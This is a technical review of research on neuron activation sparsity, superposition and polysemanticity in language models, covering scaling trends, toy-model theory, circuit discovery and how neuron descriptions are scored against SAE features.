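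In the table above, critical sparsity for neurons rises steadily with size in Gemma and Llama. The trend is less regular in Qwen, where the 3B model has a higher value than the 7B and the 14B a higher value than the 32B. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that sparsity tends to increase with size but that size alone doesn't determine it.

They also found supporting evidence without dropping anything. The effective rank of a set of activation vectors is roughly the number of directions over which the vectors are spread. The ratio of effective rank to the number of neurons fell as models grew. This suggests more redundancy in larger models, although activations can occupy few directions even when every neuron is active.

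*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence. It took SiLU models of several sizes, replaced the activation function with one that gives zero for negative inputs, and continued training. Without any penalty on activations, the share of zero activations was 6 percentage points higher at 1.84 billion parameters than at 0.07 billion, a small change for a 26-fold increase in size.

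### The evidence that scale hardly matters

Luo and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained ReLU and SiLU models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, kept their proportions similar and measured sparsity repeatedly during training. They then fitted a curve to each model's active fraction A as a function of the amount of training data D:

$$A_{\text{ReLU}}(D) = e^{-cD^{\alpha} + b} + A_0, \qquad A_{\text{SiLU}}(D) = A_0 - \frac{c}{D^{\alpha}}$$

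The constants b, c and α differ from model to model, and c and α are positive. In both formulas, the active fraction approaches a limit A_0 as the amount of data increases. It falls toward the limit in ReLU models, which become sparser, and rises toward it in SiLU models, which become denser.

The limiting active fraction hardly depended on model size. For SiLU, it fell from 40.9% in the smallest model to 38.2% in the largest. For ReLU, it rose from 6.1% to 7.8%, and the later 2.4-billion-parameter model was at 6.5%. Sparsity also varied little with size in the older OPT models, with 96% zeros at 1.3 billion parameters and 97% at 6.7 billion.

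Luo and colleagues also compared the active fractions for 71,549 vocabulary tokens across their models and found that most tokens had a similar value at every size. The distribution of firing rates was also similar overall, though it varied between sizes in the first and last layers. They suggest, as an assumption, that neurons specialise in much the same way in small and large models.

A model's shape affected its sparsity more than its size did. Nine versions of the 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU model differed in the ratio of residual stream width to number of layers. The active fraction rose linearly with this ratio up to about 114, then levelled off at around 8%. Deep, narrow models were therefore sparser, but the most extreme ones trained unstably and predicted text less well.

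### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "wide". Li and colleagues added neurons to each MLP layer while leaving the residual stream unchanged. Luo and colleagues varied the width of the residual stream and kept 2.5 neurons per residual coordinate. Wider models can therefore be sparser in one study and denser in the other without contradiction. The two studies agree on depth. Li and colleagues found more sparsity when they added layers to T5 without widening it, which makes it narrower relative to its depth, and Luo and colleagues also found more sparsity in relatively narrow models.

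Shape might also explain some of the irregularity in Qwen. The 7B model has a lower critical sparsity than the 3B model and is relatively wider, with 128 residual coordinates per layer of depth compared with 57. But the 32B model is relatively narrower than the 14B model and still has a lower critical sparsity. Shape can't explain the trend in Gemma, because the larger Gemma models are relatively wider, which should have made them denser.

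Comparing models after the same number of training tokens can exaggerate the effect of size, because smaller models approach their limits faster. After 10 billion tokens, the fitted SiLU curves give active fractions of about 37.5% for the smallest model and 32.4% for the largest. That gap of about 5 points is almost twice the 2.7 points that remain with unlimited data. Lomeli and colleagues trained larger models on proportionally more data, so their 6-point difference combines the effects of size and data.

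The size ranges barely overlap. Where they do, the results are fairly close. Critical sparsity rises by 4 points between the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models, compared with 2.7 points for SiLU across the whole range that Luo and colleagues tested. Gemma's steepest increase, 11 points, comes between 4 and 12 billion parameters, a range the controlled experiments don't cover. The finding that size hardly matters might not extend to models that large.

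The choice of test could also contribute. Szatkowski and colleagues found that one can generally drop more activations on tasks where a model is more accurate. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, so their critical sparsity could rise partly because the questions are easier for them. A perplexity test avoids this problem, but nobody has yet applied one to a controlled series of gated models with tens of billions of parameters.

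In ReLU models with similar proportions, the percentage of active neurons shows little sign of falling with size. In large gated models, the share of dispensable neurons probably grows with size, but that is weaker evidence about how many neurons respond to the input.

### What a larger model means for someone reading its neurons

To explain what a model does on a token, a researcher has to account for the neurons it needs, so needing a lower percentage of neurons helps only if the number also falls. In Gemma 3, the number rises with model size. The table below combines each model's critical sparsity with its dimensions to show how many neurons the model needs on an average token to keep 99% of its accuracy.

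| Model | Share of neurons kept | Kept per layer | Kept in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 49.8% | 3,400 | 89,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.4% | 4,200 | 144,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.5% | 4,700 | 225,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.9% | 5,600 | 345,000 |

The share of neurons kept almost halves from the smallest model to the largest, while the number nearly quadruples. The same happened in the models that Lomeli and colleagues tested. Between their 0.07- and 1.84-billion-parameter models, the number of neurons per layer grew 3.5-fold, while the active fraction fell by 6 percentage points, far too little to offset that growth.

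If the percentage of active neurons doesn't change with model size, as Luo and colleagues found, the number of active neurons grows in proportion to the total. The number falls only if the percentage drops faster than the model gains neurons. This happens twice in the table of critical sparsity, from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 3B and from 7B to 14B. Both are exceptions in a family whose sparsity varies irregularly with size, and the 32B model needs about three times as many neurons per token as the 14B model.

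Larger models could still be easier to interpret if their neurons became more selective. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that recur across independently trained language models with up to 30 billion parameters. It matches two neurons from different models if each is the other's closest counterpart, measured by the correlation between their activations over about 10 million tokens.

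The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons would have only about 7 to 15 times as many matched ones. The matched neurons were also more selective in larger models, with output directions that more strongly favoured a small set of vocabulary tokens. One neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model distinguished JavaScript from other programming languages almost perfectly.

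The unmatched neurons, a majority that grows with model size, showed almost no selectivity on the same measure at any size. Dravid and colleagues treat this measure as a proxy because there is no agreed test of whether a neuron has a single meaning. On this evidence, larger models contain more neurons that a person could hope to interpret, but these neurons make up a smaller share of the total.

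## Why a sparsely active neuron can still have many meanings

A neuron that fires on only a few percent of tokens can still respond to many different concepts, because most concepts are much rarer than that.

### How often neurons fire and how often concepts occur

Li and colleagues found that, on average, 2.7% of neurons in T5-Base are active for a given token. The average neuron therefore fires on 2.7% of tokens, about one in 37, or once every sentence or two.

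Few concepts are that common. In the training data of the 512-neuron model described earlier, only about one token in 770 is Arabic script. If each of the 3,072 neurons in a T5 layer responded only to a concept that rare, about four would be active on an average token, instead of 83. Many concepts are rarer. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens. The average T5 neuron fires on 27,000 tokens per million.

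Neurons with typical firing rates therefore can't each be dedicated to a narrow concept. But not every such neuron has to be polysemantic, because one could fire once in 37 tokens by detecting something as common as a punctuation mark.

A stricter limit on how many neurons can be active lowers the average firing rate. In the model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, at most 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active on each token, so the average neuron fires at most once in 1,024 tokens. That is slightly less often than Arabic script appears, but it still allows nearly 1,000 firings in a million tokens, enough to cover hundreds of features as rare as a little-known person's name. Individual neurons can fire far more often, because the limit constrains only the average.

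### Combinations of neurons

A layer can also represent features by combinations of neurons. The number of ways to choose 83 active neurons out of 3,072 is

$$\binom{3072}{83} \approx 10^{164}$$

Even when only 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active, there are about 5 × 10²⁶ possible sets of active neurons, so sparse patterns can distinguish far more situations than the layer has neurons.

Most of these patterns have no practical use, because later layers must recover which features are present, even when several are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reviews how many dimensions this takes. If one linear map has to recover every combination of up to k features with a small error, the number of dimensions must grow nearly in proportion to k². For a fixed k, however, the number of features the map can recover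 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer can therefore carry many more features than it has neurons if only a few are present at a time.

### How features share neurons

A small example shows how superposition works. Suppose a layer has four neurons and there are six features to detect. Four neurons form exactly six pairs, so each feature can activate a different pair. Let a_i be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it isn't. A later layer can detect the feature belonging to neurons i and j by computing

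$$r_{ij} = \text{ReLU}(a_i + a_j - 1)$$

If only the feature for neurons 1 and 2 is present, r₁₂ is 1. Only one of neurons 1 and 3 is active, so r₁₃ = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The other four readings are also zero. Four neurons therefore represent six features without error, although each neuron responds to three of them.

The scheme fails when two features are present together. If the feature assigned to neurons 1 and 2 occurs with the one assigned to neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons activate and all six features appear to be present. But if each feature independently occurs on 1% of tokens, two or more occur together on only about 0.15% of tokens. With one feature per neuron, the layer could represent only four of the six features, and it would miss at least one of the other two on about 2% of tokens.

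Each neuron in the shared scheme fires on about 3% of tokens, close to the T5 average, and has three meanings.

Shi and colleagues calculate the trade-off for an even simpler case, where two features share a single number. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 when their feature is present and 0 otherwise, and let the network store h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present and cancel out. If each feature is independently present with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always treating the other as absent gives an expected error of p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 1% its error is 50 times smaller.

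The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

### Rare features lead to more sharing

Feature sparsity is easy to confuse with neuron sparsity. A feature is sparse if it rarely appears in the data, and a neuron is sparse if it rarely fires. Superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse, and it makes each neuron fire more often than any one of the features it helps represent occurs. In the four-neuron example, each feature occurs on 1% of tokens and each neuron fires on 3%.

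To test the effect of feature sparsity, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 input features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were usually present, but when they were rare enough, the neurons became polysemantic and the network handled more features than it had neurons. Superposition can therefore support computation as well as storage.

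At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons represented one feature while others mixed several. The neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many neurons also had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would mostly see the main feature and might wrongly conclude it was the only one. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have seen the same pattern in language models.

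Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived the effect of rarity mathematically. In their model, the correct output is a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares its input. Let W_i be the list of weights from feature i to the neurons. If the features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the output bias is optimal, the average squared error is

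$$\mathbb{E}[L] = (\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The part with κ is the loss from representing features at the wrong strength, including leaving them out altogether. The other part is the loss from interference, which is zero when the features' directions are perpendicular. κ is the kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴, which is high for a feature that is usually zero but occasionally large. For a feature that is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, where it is equally likely to be a fixed positive number or its negative, κ is 1/p. So κ − 1 is 1 for a feature present half the time and 99 for one present 1% of the time, and leaving out the rarer feature adds far more loss relative to interference.

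In the best solution, the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important are left out, and those in between share dimensions. Features share only if κ is above 3, which in this example means they are present on less than a third of inputs. Their importance must also be below the threshold for a separate dimension but above 2/(κ − 1) times that threshold. This lower limit is 22% of the threshold for features present on 10% of inputs. It falls to 2% for features present on 1% of inputs, so many that would otherwise be left out share dimensions instead.

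These calculations assume independent features, but features of text are often related. In toy models with correlated features, Elhage and colleagues found that features that often occurred together tended to have perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together were more likely to interfere. This might explain why polysemantic neurons have such odd combinations of meanings. Korean text and HTTP requests rarely appear together, so a neuron can respond to both with little risk of confusion.

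*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated features so that interference between them strengthens the signal rather than weakening it. Superposition may therefore also group related features.

Researchers define the toy models' features in advance, which nobody can do for a language model. In the closest test in language, Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller dense layer to imitate their sparse one and got polysemantic neurons.

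### One active neuron at a time

Limiting how many neurons can be active at once directly restricts superposition. In the four-neuron example, each feature needs two active neurons, so a layer that can activate only one at a time can't encode features this way.

Bricken and colleagues tried this extreme case, allowing only one active neuron at a time, as one of several attempts at enforced sparsity that they eventually abandoned. They report that it eliminated superposition but did not produce cleanly interpretable neurons. Their explanation is that models often "achieve lower loss by representing multiple features ambiguously" than by representing one feature clearly and ignoring the others. They support this explanation with a small calculation but give no figures for the experiments.

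The reasoning depends on the form of the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln q for each token, where q is the probability the model gave the correct token. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tokens and two equally common contexts, each always followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. When it is off, the model gives every token the same probability.

If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses in the second. Its average loss, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

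$$\frac{0 + \ln 1000}{2} \approx 3.45$$

If the neuron fires in both contexts, the model can give each of the two tokens a probability of one half. The loss is then

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The polysemantic neuron does much better because cross-entropy penalizes having no idea far more than being unsure between two options.

This example assumes that the model must guess blindly when the neuron is off. If the model could learn a default prediction, it could predict the second token whenever the neuron was off. A neuron that fired only in the first context would then bring the loss to zero, making the monosemantic solution the better one.

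Bricken and colleagues avoid this problem by using four equally common contexts and letting the model make a useful prediction when the neuron is off. If the neuron fires in one context, the model must choose among three tokens in the other three, and the loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model must always choose between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron again has the lower loss, though by a much smaller margin.

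The same reasoning extends to any number of contexts. If there are n of them and the neuron fires in m, the loss is

$$\ell(m) = \frac{m}{n}\ln m + \frac{n-m}{n}\ln(n-m)$$

This is lowest when the neuron fires in half of the contexts, because dividing them evenly provides the most information.

The same kind of problem arises in a whole layer where only one neuron is active at a time. Suppose the layer has 100 neurons for 1,000 equally common contexts. The loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, if each neuron covers ten contexts, but about 6.13 if 99 neurons cover one context each and the last covers the remaining 901. With 1,000 neurons, each context could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero. So the argument applies only when there are more contexts to distinguish than neurons, which is almost certainly true of language and a layer with a few thousand neurons.

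Even then, the contexts that share a neuron may be related. In the calculation, every context has a different next token, so all groupings are equally good. In real text, related contexts often have similar continuations, so grouping them should harm prediction less than grouping unrelated ones. This could produce neurons with one broad meaning instead of several narrow ones. The experiments by Bricken and colleagues suggest that this didn't happen, but without figures it is hard to tell how mixed the neurons were. A real transformer also has other layers that can supply missing information, and the limits used in practice allow more than one neuron to be active.

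Bricken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models trained with cross-entropy will generally favour polysemantic neurons, even when superposition is impossible. Their calculation shows that this can happen, but their claim that it generally happens rests mainly on their unpublished results.

### The role of the loss function

With squared error, the advantage of the polysemantic neuron can disappear. In the same two contexts, if the correct output is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others, a neuron that fires only in the first context gives an error of 0 there and 1 in the second, for an average of 0.5. A neuron that fires in both gives each of the two tokens a value of 0.5, so the error in each context is 0.25 + 0.25, and the average is also 0.5.

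Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks at different learning rates and found that they reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Each network had 1,024 ReLU neurons and had to recover 512 features from a compressed input of 64 numbers, with eight features present on average. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each.

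Starting every neuron with a negative bias, so that it was initially off, led to mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested. Penalizing activations could produce similar results, but too strong a penalty hurt performance. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, roughly one for each input dimension. These neurons mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output.

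When the loss favours neither solution, small changes to training can determine which one the model learns. Language models aren't trained with squared error, so this method might not work for them, or might make their predictions worse.

### Polysemanticity by accident

Neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) showed this in a toy network with n features and m neurons, where m ≥ n. Each input contained exactly one feature, which the network had to reproduce, and a penalty of strength λ on activations encouraged sparsity.

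At the start of training, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Let W_i be the list of weights for feature i and W_ik its weight to neuron k. Leaving out interference between features and a constant factor, each nonzero weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = \left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)|W_{ik}| - \lambda$$

The positive term is proportional to the weight, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. This threshold rises as ‖W_i‖ approaches 1, so more weights shrink to zero until only one is left. The neuron that starts with the largest weight usually ends up representing the feature.

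Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them is likely to lose the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron's activation positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU at the output then separates them without error, so nothing in training pushes them apart. Half of all collisions are of this harmless kind, which gives an expected number of polysemantic neurons of about

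$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256 and 4 out of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the results roughly matched the predictions. Adding neurons makes collisions rarer, but the network needs more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature, before the expected number of polysemantic neurons falls below one.

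The result depends partly on the penalty on activations, which concentrates each feature on a single neuron. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that other winner-take-all processes, perhaps driven by activation functions, could have a similar effect, but they didn't test this.

The result also depends on two features never appearing together in training. A reader of the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes did. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this assumption matters, but considered it fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, several features were usually present, and a penalty on activations made neurons more monosemantic. This fits the reader's prediction, but it is only suggestive because the two setups differ in other ways too.

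The harmless collisions also require negative activations, which gated neurons can produce but ReLU neurons can't. If the positive and negative sides of a neuron were counted as separate units, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do for gated models, the neurons in this toy network wouldn't be polysemantic. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that features could also share a neuron harmlessly if the surrounding context made clear which one was present. This possibility is more relevant to ReLU language models, but their experiments didn't cover it.

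### What a stricter limit could remove

A limit on active neurons is most likely to help when features are spread over several neurons. This happens in superposition, but it can also happen when features do not overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features. A limit on active neurons favours aligning each feature with a single neuron, because each feature then activates one neuron instead of two.

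The same pressure acts against superposition. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by penalizing activations, but this raised the loss. They argue that the increase could be smaller if inactive neurons required no computation, because a network could then replace a shared neuron with several dedicated ones and do almost no extra computation. A limit of 8 active neurons out of 8,192 still allows superposition, but a feature that uses several of the eight leaves fewer for other features.

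Reducing average activity without imposing a fixed limit may not be enough to give each neuron a single meaning. Korznikov and colleagues note that softmax linear units, an activation function that takes this approach, can hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them.

Limiting how many neurons are active can't solve the problem of having more contexts to distinguish than neurons. Even with one active neuron per token, the strictest possible limit, using the same neuron for several contexts can still lower the loss. Adding neurons helps because each one could then cover fewer contexts. With eight active per token, going from 8,192 to 81,920 neurons would lower the average firing rate from once in 1,024 tokens to once in 10,240. The contexts that share a neuron might still be unrelated, however.

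Accidental sharing can also persist under a stricter limit, and pressure towards sparsity may even cause it. Lecomte and colleagues instead suggest intervening during training by duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy specializes in a different feature. They did not test this, and they leave open how much of the polysemanticity in real models is accidental.

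## How much can be read from the neurons of ordinary models

We have good theoretical reasons to expect polysemantic neurons in ordinary models, but we can't tell from theory how much a person can still learn from them. A sparse architecture helps interpretability only if its neurons are easier to read than those in dense transformers.

### Neurons that match known concepts

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for readable neurons in seven GELU transformers from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They labelled text for more than 100 features, such as whether it was Python code, and trained simple classifiers called probes to detect each feature from at most k neurons. Setting k = 1 finds the single neuron that best tracks the feature.

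The probe's errors are also informative. A neuron that fires on nearly every politician's name but also on many other inputs may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something broader, such as political text in general.

In early layers, many features were readable only from combinations of polysemantic neurons. The phrase "social security", for instance, activated several neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Based on the weights, the first quarter of the MLP layers appeared to use much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to one context, such as Python code, though Gurnee and colleagues thought there was no method yet for proving that a neuron is monosemantic.

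Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, which is a different trend from a fall in the fraction of neurons that are active. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into narrower features, and many did not change.

### A small circuit for subject-verb agreement

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Circuits are a better test of whether the model uses it, and the grammar experiment by Arora and colleagues is the strongest evidence so far that neurons are good units for building circuits.

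Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The task used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding a circuit and 40 pairs for testing it. One sentence in each pair had a singular subject and the other a plural one. The score m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the number a model assigns to a token before converting it to a probability.

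Let m(M) be the average score of the whole model and m(∅) the score when every unit is held at its average activation. For a circuit C, m(C) is the score when only the units in C can vary, and m(C̄) is the score when only the units outside C can vary. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

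A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model scores 5 and the fully ablated model scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit scores 1.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. Completeness matters because even if a circuit can do a task alone, other units might be able to do it too.

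Arora and colleagues chose the units by estimating each one's effect on m and keeping those with the largest effects. They first used integrated gradients, which moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other, averages the gradient of m over those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. With this method, neurons already had the hundredfold advantage over MLP outputs, but circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

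A method called RelP closed this gap. For each sentence, it freezes the attention pattern, the normalisation factors and the curved part of SiLU at their current values. The rest of the model is then linear except where a gated neuron multiplies its two readings. Multiplying each reading by its gradient counts this product twice. If the readings are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but the contributions sum to 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at these points so that the contributions add up to the output.

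The circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier came from RelP. Its faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect, as good as those of circuits built from SAE features. The circuit contains about 0.04% of the model's 458,752 neurons. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position. RelP's approximations affected only the choice of neurons, since the final tests used the original model.

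If anything, the comparison gave SAEs an advantage. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, leaving an error that neurons don't have, and the SAE circuits were allowed to include this error even though it has no interpretation.

The result held when the method used only one sentence of each pair. It also largely held in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and in both models they came close to circuits of SAE features.

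The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. A person could read a list of 200 neurons, but not a diagram with 100,000 arrows. Enforced weight sparsity addresses this problem.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model might answer this by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, Austin. Earlier work had used learned features to trace these steps in another model.

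For the Dallas question, automatic tracing selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

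Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

This shows that some neurons in a dense transformer have understandable roles in a chain of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the 23 were chosen for their descriptions and make up only 9% of the neurons the tracing found.

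### Why a small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons

A behaviour can depend on few neurons even if each of them also serves unrelated behaviours. In the grammar test, every sentence followed one of four patterns, so most of the other things a neuron responds to never appeared. Under those conditions, a polysemantic neuron works as well as a monosemantic one.

Some of the neurons in Arora and colleagues' examples are easier to interpret than others. They examined a 500-unit circuit for sentences with a phrase between the subject and the verb, using descriptions that a language model had written of each neuron's positive and negative activations. One neuron in layer 17 fires positively on plural nouns in several languages, which is easy to understand and relevant to the task. One in layer 30 fires positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.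 Another neuron's descriptions mention Spanish and Italian words for one sign and names such as Lamborghini for the other.

They also removed 12 neurons by hand from the circuits in their case studies because these neurons were always active and gave no information specific to the task. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that automatic descriptions need to improve.

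Researchers can partly test whether circuit neurons serve other behaviours. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each example, they took the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effects. They defined a task's circuit as the neurons selected in at least half of its examples.

Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 26.8 points. Neurons are therefore fairly specific to a task. However, on one of the six tasks, working out who received something in a sentence, zeroing the task's own circuit did not change accuracy.

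But most of the neurons selected for one example did not recur in others. In the median case, only about 4% belonged to the task's circuit. Some of this variation may be noise, because 10% of a model's neurons is at least 22,000, far more than the 200 in the grammar circuit. The grammar sentences were also much more alike than the examples in most tasks. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them, as only 16% of the neurons that either method put in a task's circuit appeared in both.

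Li and Subramani found that in Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE features were about as task-specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent, so SAE features did not solve the consistency problem.

Being specific to one of six tasks is also a much weaker property than having one meaning. The neuron described earlier, which responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, would look task-specific in any set of tasks that included only one of them.

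### Scoring descriptions of neurons

A more direct test is to describe what a neuron responds to and check whether the description predicts where it fires. Unmodified neurons have usually done worse than SAE features on such tests. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, and the features scored significantly higher. Researchers also inspected a separate sample by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) found scores of about 0.7 for strongly active features and below 0.4 for strongly active neurons.

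These comparisons don't show whether neurons score badly because they fire too often. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by making neurons sparser after training, counting a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 or 256 most active on a token.

They used the same procedure for neurons and SAE features:

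1. Collect text on which the unit is active, covering weak as well as strong activations.
2. Show 40 short examples to a language model, which writes a description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model acting as a judge, along with new examples, half of which activate the unit.
4. In the detection test, ask the judge which texts activate the unit. In the fuzzing test, mark some tokens in each text and ask whether they are the ones that activate it.

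Guessing gives a score of about 0.5 on both tests. Fuzzing scores correlated with human ratings of the descriptions at 0.69, and detection scores at 0.59. The table shows median scores.

| Model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
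| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on MLP outputs, 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Controls | Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Controls | SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Keeping 32 neurons instead of 256 raised the scores by at most 0.03. In Llama, the sparser neurons still did no better than an SAE with random weights.

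The smaller Gemma SAE has about 16,000 features, of which typically 35 to 50 are active on a token. A layer of Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons, of which the stricter rule keeps 32. The number of units and their average firing rates are therefore similar, yet the SAE scores 0.11 higher on both tests. A low firing rate does not seem to be enough to make a unit easy to describe. The direction the unit reads also matters, and an SAE can learn any direction.

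These tests evaluate a unit only by the text that activates it, but Paulo and colleagues found SAE features that were hard to describe this way and easy to describe by their effect on the model's output. The same could be true of some neurons. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for trained transformers and ones with random weights, so a high score does not prove that a unit reflects something the model learned.

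### What the top-k rule removes

Ye and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about neurons, partly because they used a broader set of tests. One was probing, which measures how well a few units can detect a known concept. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified neurons scored 0.876 and SAE features 0.879. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.827 and 0.846.

Keeping only the ten most active neurons lowered the scores to 0.832 in Llama and 0.768 in Gemma, below the 0.837 and 0.798 for models with random weights. The weaker activations must therefore have contained information that the probes needed.

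Neurons did better than SAEs on absorption, a test of whether a simple concept, such as words that begin with S, is split across several units. Neurons scored 0.000, the best possible result, compared with 0.087 and 0.097 for the SAEs. But the models with random weights also scored below 0.01, so a low score is weak evidence that neurons have learned clear concepts.

The ten remaining neurons also accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, compared with 70% and 59% for the SAEs. A dense transformer spreads its computation over many neurons and is not trained to work with only ten. A model trained under a top-k rule can adapt to it. Comparing such a model with a dense one that has the same rule applied after training would show how much of any gain in readability comes from that adaptation.

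A linear correction can recover much of what is lost when only a layer's strongest activations are kept. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept roughly the 50 strongest activations in each layer, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. They compared the result with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a larger set of sparsely active features. The corrected neurons reproduced the layer's output less accurately than the transcoders did, but they kept the model's final predictions closer to those of the original model.

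### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a likely reason why studies disagree about how readable neurons are. They measured how easily the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate others. When they used only each unit's strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When they sampled from the full range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores.

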